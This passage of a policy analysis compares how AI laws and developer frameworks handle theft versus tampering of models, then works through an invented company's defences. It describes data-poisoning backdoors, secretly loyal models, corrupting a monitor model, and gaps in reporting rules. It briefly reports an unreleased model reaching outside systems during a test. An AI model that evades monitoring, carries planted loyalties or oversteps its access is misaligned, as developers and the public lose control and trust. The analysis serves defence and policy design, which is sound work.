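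Public concern about insiders is still largely about secrets. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information after the arrest of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device. No government agency appears to have announced a programme of test attacks like the one Banerjee and Aarne propose.

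Anthropic used to routinely review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with the published principles it trains its models to follow. It stopped because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed, and a later rerun flagged nothing. Stopping was reasonable if the only aim was to catch ordinary mistakes. But these results are weak evidence that nobody had tampered with the data, because a careful attacker would write examples that appear to follow the principles.

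## How laws and company frameworks treat theft and tampering

The standard that Banerjee and Aarne want does not exist yet, but developers already have legal duties and published promises on security. Most of the laws and company frameworks mention tampering, usually in a word or two beside theft, and few describe an attacker.

### California's single phrase

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The text is in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

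The framework has to cover ten subjects, one of which is the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", so the law covers both tampering and theft. It describes the people responsible only as "internal or external parties", which excludes nobody and so doesn't help a security team decide which attackers to defend against. It doesn't prescribe any controls either.

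Developers may redact details whose publication would weaken their security, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The NRC similarly combines a public rule with secret guidance, but here the company writes both parts. The law also forbids materially false statements about following the framework, so a company is bound by its own wording and has little to comply with if it promises little.

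The phrase protects only weights and doesn't mention training data, training code or the instructions given to a chatbot. None of the known insider cases would clearly fall under it, even if they had all happened at companies the law covers. Linwei Ding copied documents about hardware and software, and the changes to Grok were to its system prompt. The ByteDance intern allegedly altered code, which would have affected the weights only through a training run the company had authorized.

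Poisoned data raises the same difficulty. A regulator could reasonably argue that secretly poisoning a training run is an unauthorized modification of the resulting weights. The developer could answer that only its own training program changed the weights.

The law may also have a gap for checkpoints saved early in training. It defines a weight as part of a frontier model, and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, checkpoints from the first third have not passed that threshold. A literal reading would leave them unprotected, although an attacker could tamper with one in a way that carries through to the finished model. A court might read the definition more broadly, since the law does apply to developers that have only begun training.

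### What California wants to hear about

The law's reporting rules are narrower than its rule on frameworks. Accessing, modifying or exfiltrating weights without authorization counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer would have nothing to report under this clause if a foreign intelligence service copied its best model and stored the copy on its own servers, or if the developer found a backdoor before anyone used it.

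The injury condition works badly for both threats. Harm from a stolen model might come years later and in another country, and investigators would have to connect it to the stolen copy. A subverted model might quietly favour one politician for years without physically hurting anyone.

Another clause might apply to a secretly loyal model. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, whether or not the deception causes injury. But it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A developer that discovered a secret loyalty through a targeted audit, probably the most likely way to find one, might therefore have no duty to report it.

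Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary each year. The summaries will be poor evidence of how often theft and tampering happen, because developers don't have to report harmless cases.

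Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would remove the injury condition. It lists as incidents both the "unauthorized exfiltration" of a model's weights and their "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification". Engineers change weights constantly and sometimes by mistake, so the words "deliberate" and "malicious" are understandable, but they also make tampering harder to report than theft. A developer that notices the damage first and finds the culprit later, as ByteDance may have done, could delay reporting until it was sure of malice.

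### The EU Code asks developers to name their attackers

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

In the chapter's sixth commitment, developers agree to protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough to keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable. The commitment names theft but not tampering. Unauthorized access covers an intruder who breaks in to alter a checkpoint, but it does not obviously cover an employee who misuses legitimate access to the training data, or a stranger who poisons a public web page and never enters the developer's systems.

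Unlike SB 53, the Code requires each developer to set a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors its protections are meant to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders and any others it expects. This is the nearest thing in these laws to a design basis threat, although the NRC writes the threat for its licensees, while each signatory to the Code writes its own. The Code doesn't require the goal to distinguish thieves from tamperers, but a developer could easily do so.

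The appendix then sets out the protections. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy organization, summarizes the main ones as fixing vulnerabilities, keeping intruders off the network, protecting unreleased parameters (the weights), and guarding against insiders. The measures for parameters mostly guard against copying, and include a register of every place where the weights are stored, encryption, and tight control of the software that can access them. The insider measures also include checking training data for signs of tampering.

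Because of that last item, a signatory can't satisfy the appendix with theft controls alone. But the item is one short instruction that doesn't specify how thorough the check should be. Under the Code's general principles, developers will often need to adopt at least the state of the art. That standard is demanding for encrypting a file, but it may not be for finding a planted loyalty, since auditors in Lamerton and Roger's experiment often failed.

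The commitment also exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download from these protections, which makes sense only for theft. A thief would have no reason to steal such a model, since a better one is free. A tamperer might still want to alter it if banks or government offices use it, because the existence of a better free model does not protect those customers. Small, cheap models with many users are the most likely to be exempt while still being targets for tampering.

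The Code is stricter than California about reporting theft. A serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, calls for a first report within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The Code doesn't list secret modification as a separate kind of incident, although a developer would presumably report a break-in that led to it.

### The defense act lists the threats separately

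The US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, has two sections on AI security. Section 1512 requires a department-wide security policy for AI that the Department of Defense uses. The policy must deal with counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorized access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Two of these, counterfeit parts and data poisoning, are forms of tampering. This emphasis suits a customer like the department, which loses little if someone copies a commercial model it rents but could lose a great deal if the model has a backdoor. A report on threats and security measures is due by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

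Section 1513 matters more to developers because it concerns the AI that the department buys. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) describes an instruction to develop a security framework with industry and universities, weighing the costs of each requirement against its benefits. The section lists tampering by adversaries and the theft or exposure of AI systems as separate risks, alongside insider and supply chain threats. It covers source code, training data and development methods as well as weights. The changes the ByteDance intern allegedly made would fit this wording much better than they would fit California's.

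The section also requires the department to consider that highly capable attackers may be interested in the most capable systems, and to match the strength of protection to the risk. This falls short of a threat baseline, which would describe what such attackers can do.

Ferraro writes in *CMMC for AI*, a law firm's analysis, that the framework would cover both cybersecurity and physical security, and he calls the requirement an important first. CMMC is the department's existing system for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. Once the department writes the new framework into its contract rules, companies will have to follow it to sell AI to the Pentagon. The department may not have finished the framework, so it is unclear whether the law's separation of theft from tampering will lead to separate controls.

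### Anthropic's two sets of attackers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. The policy separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic calls the recommendations ambitious and declines to commit to following them on its own. Most of the policy's language about altered models is in the recommendations.

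Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for its own models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the security protections aim to prevent weights "from being illicitly obtained". An older version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), quoted in the critical LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, described the attackers it covered. They included politically motivated hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The test was whether Anthropic was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

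This is a fairly good threat baseline for theft because it is specific enough for critics to argue about whether the company meets it, as the post does. But it was not written with tampering in mind, and the exclusions show why that matters.

In May 2025, Anthropic removed "sophisticated insiders" and state-compromised insiders from the scope of the standard. The 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The changelog's reasons for the exclusion concern only theft and misuse. Anthropic mainly worried that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. Its other concern was the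 automation of AI research, where it had in mind sabotage by AI systems rather than by people.

The argument is reasonable for theft, but it does not work for tampering, because one employee is enough and the number of people who could do it matters less than what each could plant. The excluded employees are also largely the people who train the models, so a standard for tampering would probably have to start with them.

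Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much broader. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, a developer should make a strong case that attackers could not cause catastrophic harm through "stolen or modified model weights". For models that could automate the work of the developer's own researchers, the case has to cover attackers backed by the most powerful states and insiders with the highest level of access, explicitly including the chief executive. Including executives is an improvement on Banerjee and Aarne's proposed standard, whose levels leave them out. However, Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer have the final say on whether the company's own risk assessments are adequate. The company's board, a separate trust and at least 200 employees do see the unredacted version.

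The recommendations have two limits. The policy suggests security "roughly in line with" RAND's SL4 against both theft and modification of weights, but RAND designed that level to prevent theft. Anthropic is also concerned here with modifications that lead to a catastrophe, such as stripping a model's safeguards so that it will help design a weapon. A developer could guard against those without looking for a planted loyalty to a politician, which is a different attack.

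The policy also says companies or states bound by a credible safety agreement would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This could make sense for theft if the agreement removed the fear of falling behind. It is less convincing for sabotage, because a government can sign an agreement and still prefer that its rival's models fail.

Anthropic has begun to address tampering elsewhere. It plans to keep central records that should help software find suspicious insiders and training data that conflicts with the company's published principles. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, and treats this as a separate claim from the security of weights. The phrase appears to include a person training a model to have bad goals. If so, this is one of the few public assessments of subversion that any developer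 has made.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) includes a chapter on managing security risks. OpenAI presented the later document as an account of how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code, and said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation.

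SB 53 requires the newer document to address modification as well as transfer, and the EU Code also requires OpenAI to decide which attackers it is defending against. The older framework gave outsiders little information about which attackers those were. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, suggested that the company discuss which threats and actors it planned to withstand and which it did not, as Anthropic had done. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI excludes anyone, and the company can't easily fail its own standard. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The rewrite followed an incident in which an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, so it probably didn't focus on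 human tamperers.

Unlike Anthropic's list, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses graded levels of security. It recommends a level of protection when a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that the levels show where it most needs to "curb exfiltration risk". The levels follow RAND's, so the attackers they address are, in effect, those in RAND's tiers.

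The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework introduced a "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, considers this one of the version's main improvements. RAND has no such level. Its SL2 omits insiders and its SL3 includes them, so it is unclear from the name alone whether "2+" covers a dishonest employee. The commentary also criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

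Google's catalogue of AI threats includes tampering, but its safety framework concentrates on theft, probably because the framework starts from what a model can do. A model that can help build a weapon is dangerous if stolen, so its capability is a sensible guide to how well its weights need guarding. The damage from a subverted model depends more on who relies on it. A model with no dangerous capabilities could still be worth subverting if thousands of officials used it to draft policy, and a scheme that ranks models only by capability would give it weak protection.

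This emphasis is common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers and describes their security measures in terms of securing model weights.

### The wording side by side

The table gives Anthropic two rows because its promises and its recommendations differ so much.

| Text | Theft | Tampering | Attackers | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
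| SB 53 | Named, for unreleased weights | Named, for the same weights | "Internal or external parties" | Developer chooses |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Named | Not in the main commitment; appears in the appendix | Developer must specify them | Many against copying, plus a check of training data |
| Defense act, section 1512 | Only as unauthorized access | Data poisoning and counterfeit parts | Not described | Left to the department's policy |
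| Defense act, section 1513 | Named | Named separately | Insiders and highly capable attackers | Left to the department's framework |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Main purpose | Not part of the stated test | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted state programmes; excludes sophisticated and state-compromised insiders | Mostly limits on access to weights |
| Anthropic, advice to industry | Named | Named, where it could lead to catastrophe | Up to top states and the chief executive | RAND's SL4 for both, plus monitoring of insiders |
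| OpenAI | Required by SB 53 | Required by SB 53 | No list in the Preparedness Framework | General security controls |
| Google DeepMind | Main purpose | Not the purpose of its levels | Those in RAND's tiers | Graded by the risk of exfiltration |

### When one phrase covers both acts

A developer's framework under SB 53 could describe encrypted storage, a cap on outgoing data and a short list of people with access to the weights, then state that these measures prevent unauthorized modification or transfer. This is partly true, since someone who can't reach the weights can't edit them directly. The framework would probably satisfy the law even if the developer kept no record of where its training data came from and never tested a model for backdoors, and readers of the framework wouldn't learn about either gap.

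Anthropic (2026) still displays the non-binding plans for ASL-3 that it wrote in 2024, and they show how this can happen without bad faith. The plans include requiring several people to approve any access to the weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and checking the origin of software packages. These measures are sensible, and the software checks would help against some tampering. But the plans include no matching check on the origin of training data, which an attacker could poison without installing any software.

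A broad phrase like "unauthorized modification" also has advantages, because it covers attacks that are neither theft nor backdoors in products. For example, an employee could fine-tune an internal copy of a model to remove its safeguards, use it on the company's own machines to plan a crime, and delete it afterwards. A rule against theft would not apply because no weights would leave the company, and a rule about backdoors in products would not apply because customers would never receive the altered model.

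Broad wording is also useful early in an investigation. A developer that finds an intruder with read and write access to its checkpoints may not know for weeks whether the intruder came to copy them or to alter them. If legal duties applied only once the developer had classified the incident as theft or tampering, it could lose time arguing about motive.

California could keep that breadth and make evasion harder by requiring each framework to describe its practices against modification and against transfer under separate headings, much as the NRC's rule covers sabotage and theft in separate paragraphs. A company with no practices against modification to describe would then have to leave that section of its published framework blank.

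## Where theft and tampering call for the same defences and where they do not

If California required developers to describe their practices against theft and tampering under separate headings, many practices would belong under both. Others would belong under only one, and a few that help against one threat make the other worse. A limited search found no published proposal for separate theft and tampering baselines at AI developers, so the comparison here is original analysis. It uses an invented company with invented numbers.

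### Five assets, ranked twice

The company has almost finished training a model with 2 terabytes of weights and will soon sell access to it. Last year it published the weights of a smaller model, which banks and government offices still download from its website. It also has a safety classifier (a small model that blocks requests for help with weapons), a filter that removes junk and poisoned data from training text, and its training code.

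The theft ranking depends on what a copy would give a thief who could not get the same thing elsewhere. The tampering ranking depends on how many people and later models a secret change would reach, whether the attacker would have to do anything else, and how easily the company could reverse the change. Both rankings assume the attack succeeds. They ignore the company's existing defences, as the IAEA advises for assessments of what an adversary can achieve.

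| Asset | Theft rank | What a copy gives the thief | Tampering rank | What a secret change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | 1 | A capable model without the cost of training it | 2 | Everyone who uses this model, and models built from it |
| Training code | 2 | Much of the recipe for a comparable model | 1 | Every model the company trains until someone finds the change |
| Data filter | 3 | Knowledge of which poison would get through | 4 | Later models, if someone also supplies the poison |
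| Safety classifier | 4 | A private copy on which to practise evading it | 5 | Dangerous requests that contain the attacker's trigger |
| Openly released weights | 5 | Nothing, since anyone can download them | 3 | Every customer who downloads the altered file |

Openly released weights differ most between the two rankings. RAND leaves published models out of its scheme because there is no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download. This is right for theft, but a company that ranked its assets only by theft might keep the download page on an ordinary web server behind an ordinary password. Someone who replaced the file there could get a tampered model into banks and government offices without breaching the company's research network. The company could restore the correct file on its own page, but it could not replace the copies its customers had already downloaded.

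Ranking the training code above the unreleased weights for tampering is more debatable, because a change to the weights might affect millions of people as soon as the model goes on sale. The code ranks higher because if the company noticed that its model behaved oddly and trained a new one with the same altered code, the new model would probably behave oddly too.

The safety classifier ranks last for tampering because the company could reinstall an earlier version in a day, and because a dangerous request would still have to get past the main model's own refusals. It would rank higher at a company that relies on one model to monitor other models' work. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay by a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, suggests that a saboteur might only need to corrupt such a monitor, for example by planting backdoors in the data used to fine-tune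 it.

The assets worth stealing don't all call for the same defence either. Under a cap on outgoing data of 100 gigabytes a year, a thief would need 20 years to copy out the unreleased weights. If the classifier takes up 2 gigabytes, the filter 1 gigabyte and the training code 50 megabytes, the thief could copy out the classifier in about a week, the filter in under four days and the code in less than five hours. The company would have to protect those three by limiting who can read them.

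### Two attacks on a timeline

At a nuclear site, guards usually have longer to stop a thief than a saboteur, because the thief still has to carry the material away. At an AI company, defenders may have longer to stop a tamperer than a thief, even though the tamperer gets in much faster.

Suppose a thief copies the unreleased weights over a connection that carries 1 megabyte per second, so the full copy takes 23 days. Staff notice the unusual traffic after three days and need two more to trace it and cut it off. By then the thief has 432 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the file. But if the thief had first compressed the weights to 500 gigabytes, one more day would have been enough to copy them all, so a faster response team would be worth paying for here.

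Suppose an outsider wants to poison the company's next model with 250 documents, the number that planted a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The documents total about 1.7 megabytes and arrive over a similar connection in two seconds, too fast for any response team to interrupt. But the attack has no effect until the model trains on the documents, keeps the backdoor through later training, passes the company's tests and goes into service.

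In this example, the company filters its data for 30 days, pre-trains the model for 90, spends 60 on post-training and another 30 on final tests. The attack succeeds on day 210 at the earliest, so the company has about nine times as long to stop it as it had to stop the thief. The extra time helps only if something makes the company suspicious.

Suppose screening the data has a 20 percent chance of revealing the poison, tests during training have a 10 percent chance, and the final audit has a 10 percent chance. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one reveals the poison is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 35 percent. Increasing the final audit's chance to 40 percent would raise that to about 57 percent, while responding a day faster would change almost nothing. The real figures could be lower, because poison written to look harmless may get past all three checks for the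 same reason.

| | Copying the unreleased weights | Poisoning the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Data moved | 2 terabytes out | About 1.7 megabytes in |
| Time to move it at 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 2 seconds |
| When the attack succeeds | When the last useful part leaves | When the altered model goes into service |
| Earliest success in the example | Day 23 | Day 210 |
| How long the attacker needs secrecy | Until the copy is complete | For as long as the backdoor is to be useful |
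| What helps the company most | A cap, or a fast response to an alarm | Better checks before release |

After copying a model, a thief has less need for secrecy than a tamperer does. A careful thief might still stay hidden for years by running the model in private and never selling access to it.

A company also has some control over how long its weights are most valuable to a thief. The developer of an unreleased model can keep it on fewer machines than a public service needs. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that stealing a model used only internally is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and possibly harder. Testing for longer before release helps against tampering, and may therefore not make theft any easier.

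### What the company can take back

Developers cannot recall stolen weights. RAND points to one leading model, and perhaps a second, that leaked permanently, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. These were smaller losses than a current frontier model would be, but the companies still could not get the files back. *AI Security Priorities* adds that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute it widely, after which even arresting the thief would not help much.

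Some of the harm from theft fades over time. Once several companies sell better models, a stolen one gives a rival little advantage, but the danger that someone will use it to help make a weapon may last much longer.

A company can undo tampering with a model if it finds the change and still has a clean checkpoint. The second condition can be hard to meet. If an attacker's 250 documents are scattered at random through 90 days of pre-training, the first will appear, on average, after 90 ÷ 251 days, or about nine hours. Only checkpoints saved before that document appears are certain to be free of the poison.

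A later checkpoint might still be usable. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to create their backdoor, and in this example the model would not reach the hundredth until about day 36 of pre-training. But the company would not know how many documents this attacker needed, so it would be taking a risk with an expensive model. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a developer may have to restart the whole run, at a cost they call financially catastrophic.

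If an insider poisons the post-training data on day 170, the checkpoint from the end of pre-training is still clean, so the company loses weeks of work rather than months. The damage is easier to reverse even though this attacker has more access. The company can rely on the checkpoint only if it knows when the change happened, so a reliable record of changes is nearly as valuable as the checkpoint.

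Replacing the model also leaves everything it produced in place. In the fictional attack that opens *AI Integrity*, the government and businesses rewrite years of software because they can't tell which parts the backdoored model spoiled. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successor through the training text it writes. The company would therefore have to trace the model's output as well as its weights, and perhaps discard text already used to train another model.

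The usual claim that theft is permanent and tampering is reversible is therefore only roughly true. Tampering is easiest to reverse when the company catches it before release. It is hard to reverse once the weights have been published, or once the model has spent nine months writing other people's software.

### Which controls work against both

About half of the company's controls could work against both threats, though most of them need different settings for each.

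| Control | Use against theft | Use against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Restrict who can read and copy | Restrict who can make changes |
| Staff vetting | Look for outside interests and foreign recruitment | Look for these and for grievances |
| Logs | Record who opened a file and how much data left | Record what changed, when, and who approved it |
| Approval by two people | Before copying weights or raising an output limit | Before changing data, code or filters, or releasing a model |
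| Cap on outgoing data | Strong for large files | None |
| Shielding against leaked radio signals | Useful against states | None |
| Screening of incoming data | Usually little | Main defence against outsiders |
| Signed hashes | None | Reveal changes to approved files |
| Saved clean checkpoints | None, and they add targets | Needed for recovery |
| Audits of the finished model | None | Last chance to find a planted behaviour |

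Vetting comes closest to working equally well against theft and tampering. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels. Employees fill in a background form modelled on the US government's, and the company checks them again every 13 to 18 months, with the shortest interval at the highest level. From the middle level upward, they must also report foreign contacts. These requirements are the same whether the concern is that an employee might copy a model or alter one.

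Managers may need to watch for different signs of theft and tampering afterwards. According to the NIST commentary that the draft reproduces, disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues precede some insider crimes. The ByteDance intern would fit this pattern if the company's account of his anger over resources is true. The signs in Linwei Ding's case were different, such as an undisclosed role at a start-up and a badge that was in California while he was in China.

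With two-person approval, a company can more easily protect against only one of the two threats by accident. Thiergart and colleagues let each company choose which actions need this approval, but emphasise operations involving the most important models or the keys that protect them. A company that applied the rule only to those operations might require two people to approve copying the weights but let one person edit a training dataset alone.

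The same can happen with logs. Suppose the company deletes them after 90 days to save money. It could still investigate a 23-day theft that it noticed soon afterwards. But if it found a backdoor on day 300, it would have no record of how the poisoned documents got in on day 0, and so could not work out which other models had trained on them.

Some controls work against only one of the two threats. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded racks because a state could extract information from the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. This shielding protects against theft only, because an attacker can't plant a backdoor by intercepting those signals. Checking a hash of the weights can reveal tampering but not theft, because copying a file does not change its hash.

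Screening incoming data is harder to classify, because the SL5 draft lists theft of the protected models among the possible results of hostile input. For example, an attacker could poison a coding model that the company uses to maintain its network software, so that the model weakens the monitoring of outgoing traffic. The more a company relies on its own models to write its security software, the more its defence against theft depends on its defence against tampering.

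Controls against theft are also much easier to test than controls against tampering. The SL5 draft requires regular tests of whether data can get out, and from SL4 upward RAND asks for both automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. A tester can use a 2-terabyte file of random numbers in place of the weights, so a successful test theft does no harm. The result is clear because the tester only has to check whether the file left the network.

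A test of tampering could ruin the model, so Banerjee and Aarne would use separate test systems, although they accept that this makes the exercise less realistic. The attackers would begin with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose some of these advantages in each round. This would show roughly how much protection the defenders need before they can catch and stop an attack. The company would learn more from a failure than from a success, because finding one planted backdoor doesn't prove that it would find the next.

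### Where one defence weakens another

Developers need copies to recover from tampering, but they need to keep as few as possible to protect against theft. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep training data in several places and, ideally, to save the model at every training step. RAND warns that a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy of the weights, however good the rest of the security is.

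Suppose each place where a company stores its weights has an independent 2 percent chance of a break-in each year. A thief needs to break into only one of them, while a tamperer who wants to leave the company without a clean copy must break into all of them.

| Storage sites | Chance that a thief gets a copy | Chance that a tamperer reaches every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 1 in 2,500 |
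| 5 | 10% | About 1 in 300 million |

Most of the benefit comes from adding the second site. Each further site adds about two percentage points to the risk of theft and protects against something already unlikely. The figures in the last column are too optimistic because one administrator's password might open every site, so the people who control the second copy should be different from those who control the first.

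The company also doesn't have to protect all its data in the same way. It can keep many copies of text it collected from the public web, because the text isn't secret. It can send signed hashes of the weights to as many places as it likes, since a 32-byte hash is useless to a thief. With the hashes, the company could detect a change to the weights, and it would need only one or two complete copies to recover.

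Encryption keys cause a similar problem. At SL5, RAND rules out any backup method of recovering a lost key, because a thief could use it too. But a clean checkpoint is useless if nobody can decrypt it. A saboteur who had altered the current model could destroy the small keys to older checkpoints without touching the terabytes of data they protect. The company could divide a recovery key among five people so that any three could restore it. This would still be a backup method of the kind RAND rules out, but a thief would have to win over three people to use it.

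Limits on access to the weights can also hinder auditors. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* expects strict security to slow safety research a great deal, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, may suffer most because it often produces large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues would have researchers do this work inside the protected enclaves, but they would forbid interactive coding there and require the company to test and sign every program first. An auditor who suspects a hidden loyalty might have to wait days to test for it. RAND's isolated room, where researchers can run any code but carry nothing out, seems better for audits, provided auditors work on a copy and can't change the original.

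The two rankings can help settle such conflicts. Theft is the greater worry for the unreleased weights, so the company should accept fewer copies and slower audits. Tampering is the greater worry for the training code, so more engineers should review it, even though each of them could leak it. The published weights present no conflict, because the company can give copies and hashes to everyone.

### Three ways to write the baseline

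The company could write two descriptions of its adversaries, one for theft and one for tampering. The theft description would cover a state intelligence service, a criminal gang and an employee who wants a better job elsewhere. The tampering description would cover the same intelligence service, an employee with a grievance, a chief executive and a stranger who posts poisoned text online. The IAEA permits a similar split at nuclear sites.

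This design would let the company revise one description without the other. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that adversaries will be less interested in sabotaging AI than in stealing it, but will find sabotage much easier once a company has reasonable protection against theft. If so, the threat of tampering could grow because the company got better at preventing theft, and a single overall rating of the adversary might hide this.

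However, there is a good case against splitting the baseline. A state service that might attempt either theft or tampering would appear in both descriptions, with the same budget, hackers and recruiters. If different teams maintained the two documents, one team might assume 100 attackers and the other 50 for no good reason.

One attack can also prepare for the other. Banerjee and Aarne divide most tampering into a break-in followed by an attack on the training process, and a thief may need the same break-in. Someone with a stolen copy of the model could also test backdoors on it in private until one passed every test they could think of. If an intruder read the company's data filter and left to prepare poisoned data that would pass it, a team working only from the theft description might treat this as the loss of its third most valuable asset and close the investigation before the poisoned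 data arrived.

Two sets of documents would also take more resources to maintain. The IAEA acknowledges that even one design basis threat requires more resources and expertise from the regulator and the operator than fixed rules do, and it suggests reviewing threat descriptions about every 12 to 18 months. Banerjee and Aarne prefer a single standard for a similar reason.

A simpler design uses one description of the attacker that lists both theft and tampering as goals. The IAEA's model form and the SL5 draft do this, and Nevo's plan for reaching SL5 does so more loosely. This design covers a state that steals first and tampers later, and it avoids describing the same attackers twice.

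With a single description, nothing obliges the company to treat theft and tampering equally. It could do no more than install an output cap and encrypt its weights, and still report that it had planned for an adversary who might steal or tamper. A single description also poorly represents people who would only steal or only tamper. If the company combines the chief executive's authority, the state's budget and the gang's greed, it gets the kind of unrealistic adversary that the IAEA warns against, but if it leaves out the executive, it ignores a serious tampering threat.

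The company could instead describe each adversary once, noting whether it might steal, tamper or both. It would use its two rankings of assets as target lists, one for theft and one for tampering. It would then test its defences against each threat separately, with a pass mark for each. One team would investigate every break-in using both lists.

| Situation | Two descriptions | One description with two goals | One description with two target lists and two tests |
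|---|---|---|---|
| A gang wants weights to sell | Appears only in the theft description | Looks like a possible tamperer too | Marked as a thief only |
| A state steals the filter, then poisons public text | Each team may see only half of the attack | Covered | Covered, since one team uses both lists |
| The company has an output cap but no data checks | Falls short on tampering | Can claim to have covered both goals | Fails the tampering test |
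| The chief executive orders a secret loyalty | Fits the tampering description | Fits badly beside the outside attackers | Marked as a tamperer only |

This design has problems too. The entries for one adversary may differ so much between theft and tampering that the shared description stops being useful. A state might use a large team of hackers to steal the weights but a single recruit to alter the training code, and the company would have to record both. The pass mark for tampering would also be hard to set. Auditors often miss planted loyalties, so a company that set an honest mark might fail for years and be tempted to lower it. Still, running the test and recording repeated failures is more useful than not testing.

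This company's best choice looks like one description with two target lists and two tests. Most of the differences between theft and tampering here are in what the attacker wants to reach, how long the attack takes and what the company can do afterwards. The people who might attempt theft overlap a good deal with those who might attempt tampering, and a mark beside each name can account for most of those who fit only one group.

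The choice is less clear when the most worrying tamperer runs the company. A security team is unlikely to list its own chief executive as an adversary, and an executive who reads the document could have the entry removed. A regulator or a board could insist on a separate description of people with authority over the company's defences. A second document might then be worth the extra work, because it would cover someone the company's own list would probably leave out.
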